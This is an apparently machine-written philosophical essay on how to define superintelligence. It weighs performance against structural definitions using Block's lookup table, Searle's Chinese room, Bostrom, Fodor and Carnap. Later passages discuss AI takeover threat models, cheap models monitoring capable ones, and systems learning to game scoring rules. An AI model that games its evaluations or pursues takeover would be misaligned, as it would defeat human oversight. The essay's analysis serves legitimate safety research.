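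Block's argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might type is enough for intelligence.
2. The machine has this capacity, for conversations of up to an hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It only looks up replies that its programmers thought of, and Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
4. Therefore the capacity is not enough, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

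Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He also doesn't require a system to work like a person, so Martians with very different mental processes could still be intelligent. He rules out one kind of process without saying which kinds are acceptable.

He compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones looks like a genius but is only passing on other people's skill. A performance definition can deal with Jones without looking at his method, because his results are limited. If he loses one game he must win the other, so he always scores one point out of two and can never outperform his opponents. The trick also doesn't work against a single grandmaster. The lookup table is a harder case because no question within the hour would expose it.

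The table would be enormous even for a short conversation in simple English. Basic English, a simplified form of the language, has 850 words, which make 850⁵, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁴, strings of five words. If only one in a million of these makes sense, there are about 4.4 × 10⁸ possible remarks. For a conversation of a couple of minutes, in which the judge makes ten remarks, the table needs replies for about (4.4 × 10⁸)¹⁰, or 3 × 10⁸⁶, different sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For a full hour of ordinary English, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

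The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, uses these numbers to defend Turing. He adds the condition that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, and argues that physics guarantees this. Physicists estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber generously raises to 10²⁰⁰. Since every extra bit of conversation doubles the size of the table, a table of 10²⁰⁰ bits would cover only about 670 bits of conversation. That is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech, so a machine that sustains a longer conversation must be doing more than looking up replies.

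*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit further by including the time a signal takes to cross the store. A bigger store holds more replies but takes longer to search. Even with a bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space, the machine could keep up a conversation for about 27 seconds. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a store with a radius of one mile would hold about 2 × 10²⁸ bits, enough to cover 94 bits of conversation. Speech carries about 17 bits per second, so the machine would last 5.6 seconds.

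A machine might also pass by luck, but repeated tests make this extremely unlikely. If it can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of handling more than three-quarters of 1,000 conversations chosen at random is about one in 10²⁷, according to Shieber's 2006 paper. Real judges don't choose at random from all possible conversations, so their results are good evidence only about the kinds of conversation they try.

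Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He was attacking a claim about what "intelligent" means, and a logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could ever build it. He also argued that anyone who bans exponential searches concedes his point, because the ban is a condition on what happens inside the machine.

Block seems right about the meaning of the word. But a limit on total storage, like the rules for equal-resource comparisons, doesn't specify how a system's parts are arranged, and a tester could enforce it by measuring the machine. A performance definition with such a limit excludes every lookup table that exceeds it, which is good enough for classifying machines that somebody might build.

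A limit on size also makes it likely that a successful machine has a rich inner structure. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a common reply to arguments like Block's. If a compact program could pass the test, the best explanation would be that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. The definition wouldn't need to require these abilities, because a machine without them would exceed the size limit.

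Block has another example that a limit on storage doesn't rule out. A computer could simulate every particle in someone's body and use the results to control a robot, which would behave exactly as that person would. Block thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent too, since it is calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy, but he admits his case is incomplete. This argument is much less persuasive than his argument about the table. The table seems stupid because it does so little, whereas the simulation reproduces everything that happens in a thinking person's brain.

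A superintelligent lookup table would also be harder to fill than Aunt Bertha's. Programmers could write down her replies, but they couldn't write down a cure for a disease that nobody knows how to cure. The table's answers would have to be copied from an existing superintelligence or come about by an extremely unlikely accident. If the table existed, it would meet the performance definition but not the structural one.

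### The Chinese room

Block's table does almost no processing, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that even a sophisticated program would not be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but he runs a computer program by hand by following the rules, which tell him which symbols to hand out in reply to those that come in, purely by their shapes. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

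His argument has three steps:

1. By following the program, Searle can answer the questions without understanding any Chinese.
2. A computer running the same program has nothing that would give it an understanding he lacks.
3. Therefore the computer doesn't understand Chinese either, and running a program is never enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. A critic can respond that his head would contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the supposed Chinese system knows which symbols follow which but doesn't know that any of them refers to a hamburger.

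Other critics suggest connecting the program to a robot's cameras and limbs, or having it simulate every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replies that he could process the camera's signals without knowing what they were. For the simulated brain, he imagines a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

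Both sides of the dispute over Searle's Chinese room accept that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, because Searle assumes this in the example. They disagree about whether the room understands. If its answers were far better than any expert's in virtually every field, the room would meet the performance definition. Whether it met the structural definition would depend on who was right about understanding, and more testing wouldn't settle that.

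Speed affects what the room can do. If the program needed a trillion steps to produce each word and Searle did one step per second, he would take about 32,000 years per word. He would fail any test with a realistic deadline, while a fast computer running the same program could pass. Searle's conclusion is that neither would understand Chinese just by running the program.

In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book, Searle concludes that superintelligent computers would literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". But he accepts that appropriate behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess. Hibbard (2014) replies in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute in *The Singularity* by measuring a machine's intelligence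 only by its outputs.

### Markets, chess programs and companies

Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the stock market predicts short-term changes in the value of companies better than any individual can across a wide range of goods and services. Anyone who could usually make better predictions than the market could get extremely rich very quickly, and almost nobody does. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by investing in Bank of America, but that was a judgement about one company.

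The market has no goal and doesn't choose actions. A scoring rule for forecasts can measure its performance, but the Legg-Hutter score can't unless somebody decides what counts as an action. Because the market predicts only prices, it isn't a superintelligence by either definition.

A market that predicted everything better than any expert would be harder to classify. People could use it to make decisions by asking what would happen under each option and choosing the best. This would work well for choosing between three vaccines, but someone would still have to design them. The performance definition excludes such a market as long as the domains of interest include inventing and planning.

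Stockfish is good at steering instead. Whatever a human opponent does, it finds moves that lead to checkmate, unless, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, the opponent turns it off. No chess move can prevent that. Stockfish comes closer than the market to meeting the structural requirement, since it is a single program that searches for ways to reach a goal, but it fails both definitions because it can only play chess.

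Large companies are much more versatile. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that they are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. The blog post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes a stronger case for them, arguing that economists routinely treat organisations as having preferences and that an organisation's people and computers together have a great deal of optimisation power. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in the early 2010s, that organisations are less versatile than people.

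The objection is too simple, because a company can hire someone for almost any task a person can do. But hiring doesn't make it superhuman at all of them. A company can design an airliner, which no individual could do, because many people can work on different parts. But to win a chess game, it can do little better than hire the best player. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Companies therefore outperform individuals in many domains, but not in virtually all of them.

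Humanity as a whole comes closer, because given enough time it can do everything any person can do and much that no individual could. It arguably meets Bostrom's definition if "humans" there means individual people, but nothing made only of humans can meet the definition if the word means humanity as a whole. Genewein and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying the team of experts that a machine must beat. Humanity fails their test because it isn't ten times faster than that team.

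The structural definition excludes companies and humanity because neither is a single agent, but it also excludes Drexler's network of AI services for the same reason. The word "artificial" excludes purely human groups without excluding Drexler's network, though it is unclear whether it excludes a company where people and AI systems share the work.

### Power and intelligence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that this definition described power and would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

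Heads of state get results mainly because many people cooperate with them. A president has authority because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel contrasts this with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire, but other people got most of the benefits of their intelligence. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with national success.

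If this is right, we can learn little about people's intelligence from what they achieve for themselves. Trevithick is not a clear example, though, because we have to know what he wanted. If his goal was to make the engine work, he succeeded.

Bostrom's definition partly avoids this problem because it requires high performance in virtually all domains, and a president can order a vaccine but can't design one. If the vaccine counts as the president's achievement, the agent is really the whole government, and the case is similar to a large company.

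But presidents also do some things themselves, such as negotiating treaties, and optimisation power can measure how much the office helps them. Suppose that a president secures a treaty that one in eight people would have secured in the same office. Compared with those people, the president has shown 3 bits of optimisation power. If a private citizen would have had only a one in a billion chance of securing the treaty, the same result is worth about 30 bits compared with a private citizen, and the office accounts for about 27 of them.

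An equal-resource comparison would give both sides the same office and count only the 3 bits. This works fairly well for money, staff and legal powers, which a successor can inherit, but trust and legitimacy are harder to transfer. Soldiers who obey an elected president might refuse orders from someone a tester had put in the same office. If a machine negotiated the treaty, voters might reject good terms because they distrusted machines, or accept bad ones because they distrusted politicians more, so the result would partly measure attitudes to machines.

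It isn't clear that a fair test should equalise trust, because some leaders win it by understanding people unusually well, and removing that advantage would hide a real ability. But a king who inherits his subjects' loyalty shouldn't get credit for it. One solution is to count only the trust that each side gains during the test. The tester could hide who was typing, as in Turing's game, give each side the same money and a new account, and see how much cooperation each could win from strangers. This would be a good test of persuasion, but it couldn't show how well a machine would govern, because countries don't elect anonymous leaders.

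Equalising resources therefore answers the objection for tasks such as proving a theorem or designing an engine, where people can check the result without knowing who produced it. It only partly answers the objection for politics, diplomacy and leadership. A definition could exclude these tasks, but Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly included social skills. It would be more honest to report such tasks separately and state how much authority each side had at the start.

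A reader of Patel's essay suggests that a very capable AI might have less need for people's trust. Thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could cooperate, and a single system could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social understanding. Such a system wouldn't have to persuade its own workforce, as every human leader must. It would presumably still need people's cooperation for anything they controlled, such as permits and power stations.

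### Which verdicts matter

| Case | Performance definition | Structural definition |
|---|---|---|
| Table of Aunt Bertha's replies | No | No |
| Table of a superintelligence's replies | Yes, if it could exist | No |
| Chinese room with superhuman answers | Yes, if it is fast enough | Only if the room understands |
| Stock market | No | No |
| Stockfish | No | No |
| Large company | No | No |
| Humanity | Only if compared with individuals | No |
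| Head of state | No | No |

A good definition has to exclude Stockfish, the stock market and heads of state, because including any of them would imply that superintelligence already exists. Both definitions exclude them by requiring breadth, though excluding heads of state also depends on the tester not crediting them with the work of a whole government. A good definition also has to include Block's Martians if they far outperform us, however differently their minds work.

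Whether to count the lookup table as superintelligent is a matter of choice, because nobody will ever have to classify one. The same is true of the Chinese room, where the choice depends on the purpose of the definition. Someone who wants to know what a machine could invent doesn't need to settle whether it understands, but a philosopher of mind might care mainly about that. Whether to include humanity or a network of AI services is also a choice, but it has practical consequences, because developers could build such a network and a rule that covered only single agents would not apply to it.

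## Why AI safety arguments rest on performance

Most people who write about AI safety define superintelligence by performance, so that no dangerous system escapes notice because of its design. Their case has four steps:

1. The harm a system can do depends on what it can bring about.
2. Systems that work in very different ways can bring about the same things.
3. Nobody knows in advance which kind of system will get there, and even the engineers who train today's systems understand little of what happens inside them.
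4. A definition that people use to warn, forecast or regulate should therefore not name a mechanism.

An AI system's abilities limit the harm it can do. A program must be able to design a virus before it can engineer a pandemic, and a health ministry should worry about any program that can, however it works. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends that governments watch for three abilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. A system with one of these could threaten a country even if it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car, so it doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. Abilities set only an upper limit on harm, because a system may never try to cause it.

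Different mechanisms can do the same kind of work. Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare intelligence to an engine, explain in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this is why they don't define intelligence as a learning module, a deliberation module and something that produces desire. The stock market, Stockfish and a human brain have too little in common inside to fit that definition. But each is good at something different, so they don't show that two very different designs could both be good at nearly everything. Language models are better evidence because they learn very differently from people, yet both can now do research calculations in theoretical physics.

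Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains why the inside of a language model is so hard to understand. Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts them as it works through trillions of words. Nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what behaviour they will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Inspecting such a system for "real reasoning" would therefore be very hard.

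People have also guessed wrong about the mechanism before. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence", apparently for the first time, in an article on military technology. His definition required systems to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", to reason with general knowledge, and to replace human intelligence in industry and war. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on defining AGI, that transformers succeeded without learning as people do, which suggests that the comparison with the brain was unnecessary. The evidence was modest in 2023, when they rated language models as little better than an unskilled person at most tasks, but it is much stronger now.

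Gubrud's wording would still cause trouble because it requires a system to be as complex as a brain, and complexity can be measured in different ways. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses by the usual estimate, about 200 times the number of parameters in a 500-billion-parameter model. By that count, the model would fail the definition even if it could run an army. By another measure of complexity, it might pass.

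Adding a structural requirement to a performance definition can only reduce the number of systems it covers. The excluded systems still have all the capabilities that raised safety concerns. Excluding them makes sense only if their design also makes them safe, and someone would have to show that separately.

### Capabilities, not processes

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and similar concepts and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge capabilities, not processes. The others are to measure both range and skill, not to require physical tasks, to consider what a system could do rather than how widely people use it, to test it on tasks that people value, and to define stages rather than a single endpoint. Their stages compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" AGI, for example, matches or beats at least half of them on most cognitive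 tasks, and an "expert" one at least 90%.

Judging capabilities avoids the dispute over whether machines "really" think. Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that this question is separate from what machines can do, which is easier to measure and matters more for their effects. They also set aside Searle's "strong AI", because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, prefers the word "capability" to "intelligence", because "intelligence" may bring in assumptions from biology that nobody has tested on machines.

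*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how people talk about AGI, describes the principle as a practical choice that reflects how little we know about the mechanisms. This is partly right, since Morris and colleagues say in a footnote that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained models, may eventually make processes measurable, and that future definitions might use such measures.

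Better interpretability would remove only one of the reasons for judging AI safety by performance. Suppose researchers could read every step of a system's reasoning and found that it planned attacks by searching through a world model. A second system might plan equally effective attacks without a world model. Regulators would want to cover both systems, however well they understood the first.

### Carnap's criteria for a useful concept

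The philosopher Rudolf Carnap said that when a vague everyday concept is replaced with a more precise one, it makes little sense to call the replacement right or wrong, but it can be more or less satisfactory. He proposed four criteria for judging this: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies them to six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to environments, learning efficiently, and predicting. Many of the points also apply to defining superintelligence, though Chen doesn't attempt that.

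Definitions based only on results can differ greatly from how people normally use the word "intelligence". If intelligence means adapting to many environments, then tardigrades, tiny animals that survive freezing and enormous pressure, would count as quite intelligent. Chen also imagines a person inside a robot that is superhumanly strong and fast. Together they can solve more problems than the person could alone, but few people would say that the person had become more intelligent. Bostrom's definition avoids the tardigrade problem by comparing cognitive performance with that of humans, and comparing performance with equal resources avoids the robot problem. Even so, a definition that requires understanding is probably closer to ordinary use, since most people would hesitate to call a lookup table intelligent.

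Chen rates definitions lower for relying on words like "broad", "deep" and "complex", and Bostrom's "greatly" and "virtually all" are no more exact. Morris and colleagues use percentiles instead, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* still rates their framework as only partly testable, because they describe what a good set of tests would need without supplying the tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the framework and tries to give it a firmer empirical basis by comparing systems with people across a range of cognitive abilities. Structural definitions can be exact if they name something countable, such as the number of layers in a network, but "understanding" and "world model" are at least as vague as "greatly".

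A fruitful concept helps people to state general laws and make predictions. Carnap thought that quantities were usually more fruitful than labels, but he noted that psychologists had dropped some carefully measured quantities because they predicted nothing else. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book. If we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might be just a set of tricks for solving IQ questions. We would learn much more from knowing that it could design vaccines.

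The difficulty of judging performance matters more for superintelligence than for ordinary intelligence. Chen points out that once machines quickly solve every problem people set, testers can compare them only on problems that nobody has solved. The testers may then be unable to mark the answers. This is less serious when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a computer-checked proof, but it could be very serious for a 50-year economic plan.

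Performance definitions do well on simplicity because they need no theory of the mind. Carnap considered simplicity the least important of his four criteria and used it mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good.

Chen's own definition combines the two approaches. It requires a system both to forecast well and to gain something by acting on its forecasts, so a good result counts only if it came from a prediction. Chen also requires a system to make predictions without an outside event to trigger them, and concludes that the AI agents now in commercial use are not intelligent. This may be a reasonable way to compare minds, which was Chen's aim, but it would be a poor way to decide which systems need watching, because someone could build the same things with a system's answers whether or not an outside event triggered its predictions.

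Carnap's criteria don't always favour performance, though. One of his examples is the word "fish", which people once used for almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales and seals. The old concept depended on something an animal does, living in the sea, while the new one depends much more on how the animal is built. Zoologists preferred the new concept because it was more useful for stating general facts.

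If researchers found an internal feature that reliably predicted a wide range of abilities, intelligence could come to be defined by that feature. Nobody has found one that could define superintelligence. Even if someone did, the choice of definition would still depend on its purpose. For example, a ship's captain who wants to avoid collisions has to account for whales, even though biologists don't classify them as fish.

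### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Carnap also noticed that people arguing about probability were often using one word for two things: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of posts from 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, finds a similar confusion in Bostrom's 2014 book. Fodor thinks that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses:

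- **All human tasks:** being able to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do.
- **A single quantity:** having more or less of one general ability, rather like IQ.
- **Means-ends reasoning:** being good at predicting, planning and working out how to reach a goal.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* rates how plausible four of Bostrom's conclusions are under each meaning:

| Conclusion | All human tasks | A single quantity | Means-ends reasoning |
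|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself very quickly | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains all the "superpowers" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| It never changes its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

Bostrom's six "superpowers" are strategically important skills: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. They follow almost directly if the machine can do everything people can, but Fodor doubts that a good planner would necessarily be able to use language well or do science. Rapid self-improvement seems to require intelligence to be a single quantity, because Bostrom's equations make it grow in proportion to its current level. Absurd goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips, seem compatible with skill at planning, but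 Fodor finds them very hard to believe in a machine that can also reflect on moral dilemmas and question its own desires. No single meaning of intelligence makes all four conclusions likely, so Fodor argues that Bostrom's case works only by switching between meanings.

Müller and Cannon (2021) similarly argue in the philosophy journal *Ratio* that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the premise that superintelligence is coming concerns general intelligence, while the premise that it could have almost any goal concerns only "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If both premises use the same meaning, they say, at least one is false. Häggström (2021) agrees that their version of the argument captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk, but he defends the argument. Müller and Cannon accept that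 purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

The best reply to Fodor on rapid growth is that such growth doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. MIRI had made this point in answering an earlier critic, the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom says in the book that he could have represented ability as a profile with many dimensions, and that his equations are only illustrations. MIRI prefers an argument by Chalmers, which uses programming ability in place of general intelligence. If we can build systems that program better than we do, they can build systems that program better still, and other reasoning abilities may improve along with programming.

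A reader of Fodor's post put the point mathematically: several abilities can reinforce one another. Here is a simple case. Let *P* be a system's programming ability and *C* its ability to design chips. Suppose that neither improves itself, but each improves the other:

d*P*/d*t* = *aC* and d*C*/d*t* = *bP*

If *a* and *b* are both positive, the two separate abilities eventually grow exponentially, in proportion to *e*^(√(*ab*) *t*). If *a* and *b* are both 1 per year and both abilities start at 1, each reaches about 7.4 after two years and 20 after three.

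Fodor answered that abilities could just as well interfere with each other. In the equations, a negative *b* means that better programming makes chip design worse, and growth then doesn't run away. Even if both numbers are positive, they may shrink as the easy improvements run out. Whether growth is rapid therefore depends on how abilities actually affect each other, which a definition of "intelligence" can't settle.

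Another reader argued that a system better than people at every mental task must also be better at improving each of its abilities. That follows from the all-tasks meaning of superintelligence, and Fodor agreed that such a system would design AI better than people do. But we can't infer from this how much faster progress would be, so "unclear" seems a fairer rating than "highly unlikely" for rapid self-improvement under that meaning.

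The "highly unlikely" rating for gaining the superpowers from prediction and planning also looks less credible now. Since 2018, developers have trained models mainly to predict text, and learning to predict has given those models many other skills, such as conversing, writing programs and explaining physics. Further training has also helped.

The disagreement about absurd goals is harder to resolve. Several readers replied that a system could reason well about morality without caring about it. This is a claim about motivation, so it can't be settled by listing the system's abilities.

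Intelligence should not be treated as a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* endorses the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the idea that AI moves in a line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. A single number would be a poor description of what Schneider calls "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below human level at others.

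The all-tasks meaning is the closest to Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence. If his argument uses only that meaning, a superintelligence has the superpowers by definition. Rapid growth and bad goals then need separate evidence. Fodor's critique doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how easily someone could take both for granted.

### Is the danger true by definition?

If a superintelligence is defined as something that beats people at strategy, persuasion and hacking, it is not surprising that it would beat us. Critics can fairly ask whether the warning adds anything to the definition. MIRI accepts part of this criticism, saying that "more intelligence brings more power" is a trivial claim if "intelligence" is just a name for a kind of power. Hoscilowicz similarly warns that using the word loosely can lead to conclusions that are true by definition.

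Under Bostrom's definition, any superintelligence would be much better than people at planning a war, assuming that war is a domain of interest, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence will ever exist. Anyone who warns about superintelligence also has to show that such a system is possible, that it could arrive soon enough to matter now, and that it would have aims that conflict with ours.

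Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Kraus reports, that no law of physics requires silicon minds to stay inferior to biological ones. Davis doubted that machines' physical advantages would be decisive. He noted that elephants have bigger brains than mice and squirrels are faster than turtles, but neither advantage amounts to superintelligence. MIRI replied that machines could have a far larger advantage, since scientists who thought a million times faster than we do could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. This is good reason to believe large gaps are possible, though MIRI admits that if a discovery needed a new particle accelerator, the fast thinkers might have to wait for someone to build it.

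Nothing in the definition implies that superintelligence is near, so forecasters have to look at how quickly AI is improving. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to arrive eventually, partly because companies have strong profit incentives to build it and could use AI to speed up their research. They are unsure when it will arrive, and their reasons could hold even if it were still decades away.

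Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard it would be to give a superintelligence the right aims. They compare AI training to natural selection, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but left them craving ice cream. They expect training to produce similarly strange goals. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. The definition of superintelligence doesn't settle this dispute, because a machine that greatly outperformed us at everything could have good or bad aims.

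Outperforming people at tasks is also different from defeating them in a real conflict, since intelligence isn't the same as power. Kraus suggests that companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security, and that cheap AI models could monitor the more capable ones. Billions of other AI agents might also hinder a takeover. A definition of superintelligence could require that a system would win despite these obstacles, but fewer systems would meet it.

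A forecast of superintelligence depends on how the word is defined. Suppose, for illustration, there is an 80% chance that developers will build a system that outperforms the best experts at nearly everything by some date, and a 20% chance that such a system could defeat everyone else if it tried. Anna calls any such system a superintelligence. Ben uses the word only for one that could defeat everyone else.

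| | Chance of superintelligence | Chance that it could win | Chance of a system that could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Ben | 16% | 100% | 16% |

Ben's definition makes victory certain but superintelligence correspondingly less likely, so he and Anna forecast the same risk. Combining Anna's 80% chance of superintelligence with Ben's 100% chance of victory would be a mistake, because it would make the risk look five times as high as either of them thinks it is. Building victory into the definition is therefore harmless as long as people use one definition throughout the argument.

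### When the mechanism helps a forecast

A forecast about superintelligence can depend on how a system works even if the definition does not. Genewein and colleagues say that AI may not strictly need to be an agent to reach superhuman performance, but that the systems with the greatest impact will probably be autonomous agents. This is a prediction about what developers will build, so it could be wrong without affecting the definition of superintelligence.

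The mechanism matters most for predicting speed. In its reply to Davis, MIRI lists five questions about an intelligence explosion:

- Will the first superintelligence come from systems that improve themselves?
- How much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
- Will the improvements accelerate, or will they keep stalling?
- Will they spread to other abilities that matter more directly?
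- How fast will all this happen?

Testing what a system can do today doesn't answer any of these questions. Suppose two systems are equally good at AI research, and each needs ten rounds of improvement to reach superintelligence. One edits its own program, which takes a day per round. The other has to train a new model, which takes six months per round. The first would reach superintelligence in ten days and the second in five years, even though they had the same test scores at the start.

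Knowing how a system works can also show whether a test result will carry over to new situations. Chen imagines a bank's AI that judges loan applications extremely well for Japanese men aged 25 to 40, the group it has seen most, but does little better than guessing when a 50-year-old American applies. Testers who used only applicants from the first group would greatly overrate it. If they knew it relied on patterns specific to that group, they could predict the failure. Testing it on more kinds of applicants would also reveal the problem, but testers can't try every situation in advance, especially for a system that is supposed to do nearly everything.

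All of this works only if forecasters know which features of a mechanism matter. Someone who used Gubrud's definition to track progress since 1997 might have watched how closely computers resembled the brain, and could easily have missed the importance of transformers. With only test scores to go on, a forecaster would have noticed language models improving, but only after the improvement had begun.

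## Why ability does not settle what a system will do

A performance definition of superintelligence measures how well a system can reach goals. It doesn't specify the system's disposition, meaning what the system tends to do, including which goals it has and whether it would pursue any of them without a request. Three machines could meet Bostrom's definition equally well even if one worked on curing diseases, another planned a war, and the third did nothing until somebody typed a question.

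### Same forecasts, different destinations

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace this gap to the difference between prediction and steering. Suppose developers train several AI systems to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. The systems may have very different designs, but all the good ones will predict blue, grey or black. Their predictions are tested against the same sky, so two predictors with the same starting information will tend to agree more as they improve.

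Two systems that are very good at steering may steer toward different outcomes. Equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war will both read the terrain well and keep their troops supplied, and each may guess correctly where the other will attack. But one wants to take a city that the other wants to hold, and someone who knew only how skilled they were could not work out which was which. They might even have trained at the same academy. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter, meaning that skill at steering doesn't determine it.

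Developers need different remedies for the two kinds of failure. If a system makes bad forecasts, more data and computing power may fix them without anyone working out what was wrong. More computing power can also make a system better at steering, but toward whatever goal it already had. Yudkowsky and Soares add that no simple scoring rule measures whether a system is trying to bring about the outcomes people want, at least none that the system couldn't learn to game.

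Because ability doesn't determine a system's goals, developers can't rely on it to make those goals good, but they may still succeed in some other way.

### What the utility theorem proves

Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns choices between gambles with known odds. The theorem makes four assumptions about an agent's preferences:

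- The agent can compare any two options. It either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Its preferences don't run in a circle. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Adding the same alternative to both sides doesn't change its preference. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

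An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility.

In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. We can give pepperoni a utility of 1 for Alice and pineapple a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a plain cheese pizza and a gamble with a 60% chance of pepperoni and a 40% chance of pineapple, then cheese has a utility of 0.6. She should refuse if a waiter offers to replace her cheese pizza with a coin toss between the other two, because the toss is worth only 0.5. Bob's utilities for pepperoni and pineapple are the reverse of Alice's, and he meets the four conditions just as well.

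The usual reason to expect a capable agent to meet the conditions is that breaking them can be wasteful. For example, a diner might prefer pepperoni to cheese, cheese to pineapple, and pineapple to pepperoni, and be willing to pay $1 for each improvement. Starting with pineapple, the diner would pay to swap it for cheese, then for pepperoni, then for pineapple again, and end up with the original pizza and $3 less. Yudkowsky and Soares call behaviour inefficient if it spends resources, such as money, for nothing or passes up free ones.

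### Whether a utility function implies a dangerous goal

Critics object that saying a system maximises a utility function tells us almost nothing about its behaviour unless we restrict what counts as an outcome. A diner who pays $3 to keep swapping pizzas, for example, may enjoy the swaps enough to consider that a fair price. If an outcome can be an entire history of the world, we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else, so any behaviour maximises some utility function. The AI researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in 2018 using the example of a robot that only twitches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap is perfectly successful at behaving like a bottle cap. Bottle caps are harmless, so having a utility function in this sense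 can't be what makes a system dangerous.

The assumption that an agent can compare any two options is also doubtful. Suppose a graduate can't decide between a job in law and a job in music. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 from the law firm would make her choose law, but it doesn't. She could therefore lose the $100 by giving up law with the $100 for music, and then music for law without it. She can avoid such losses by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already given up, even though no single utility function describes her preferences.

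Even an agent that meets every condition may have a harmless goal, such as answering the current question correctly and then stopping. The theorem allows any utility function, so it cannot show that a superintelligence would want to take over the world.
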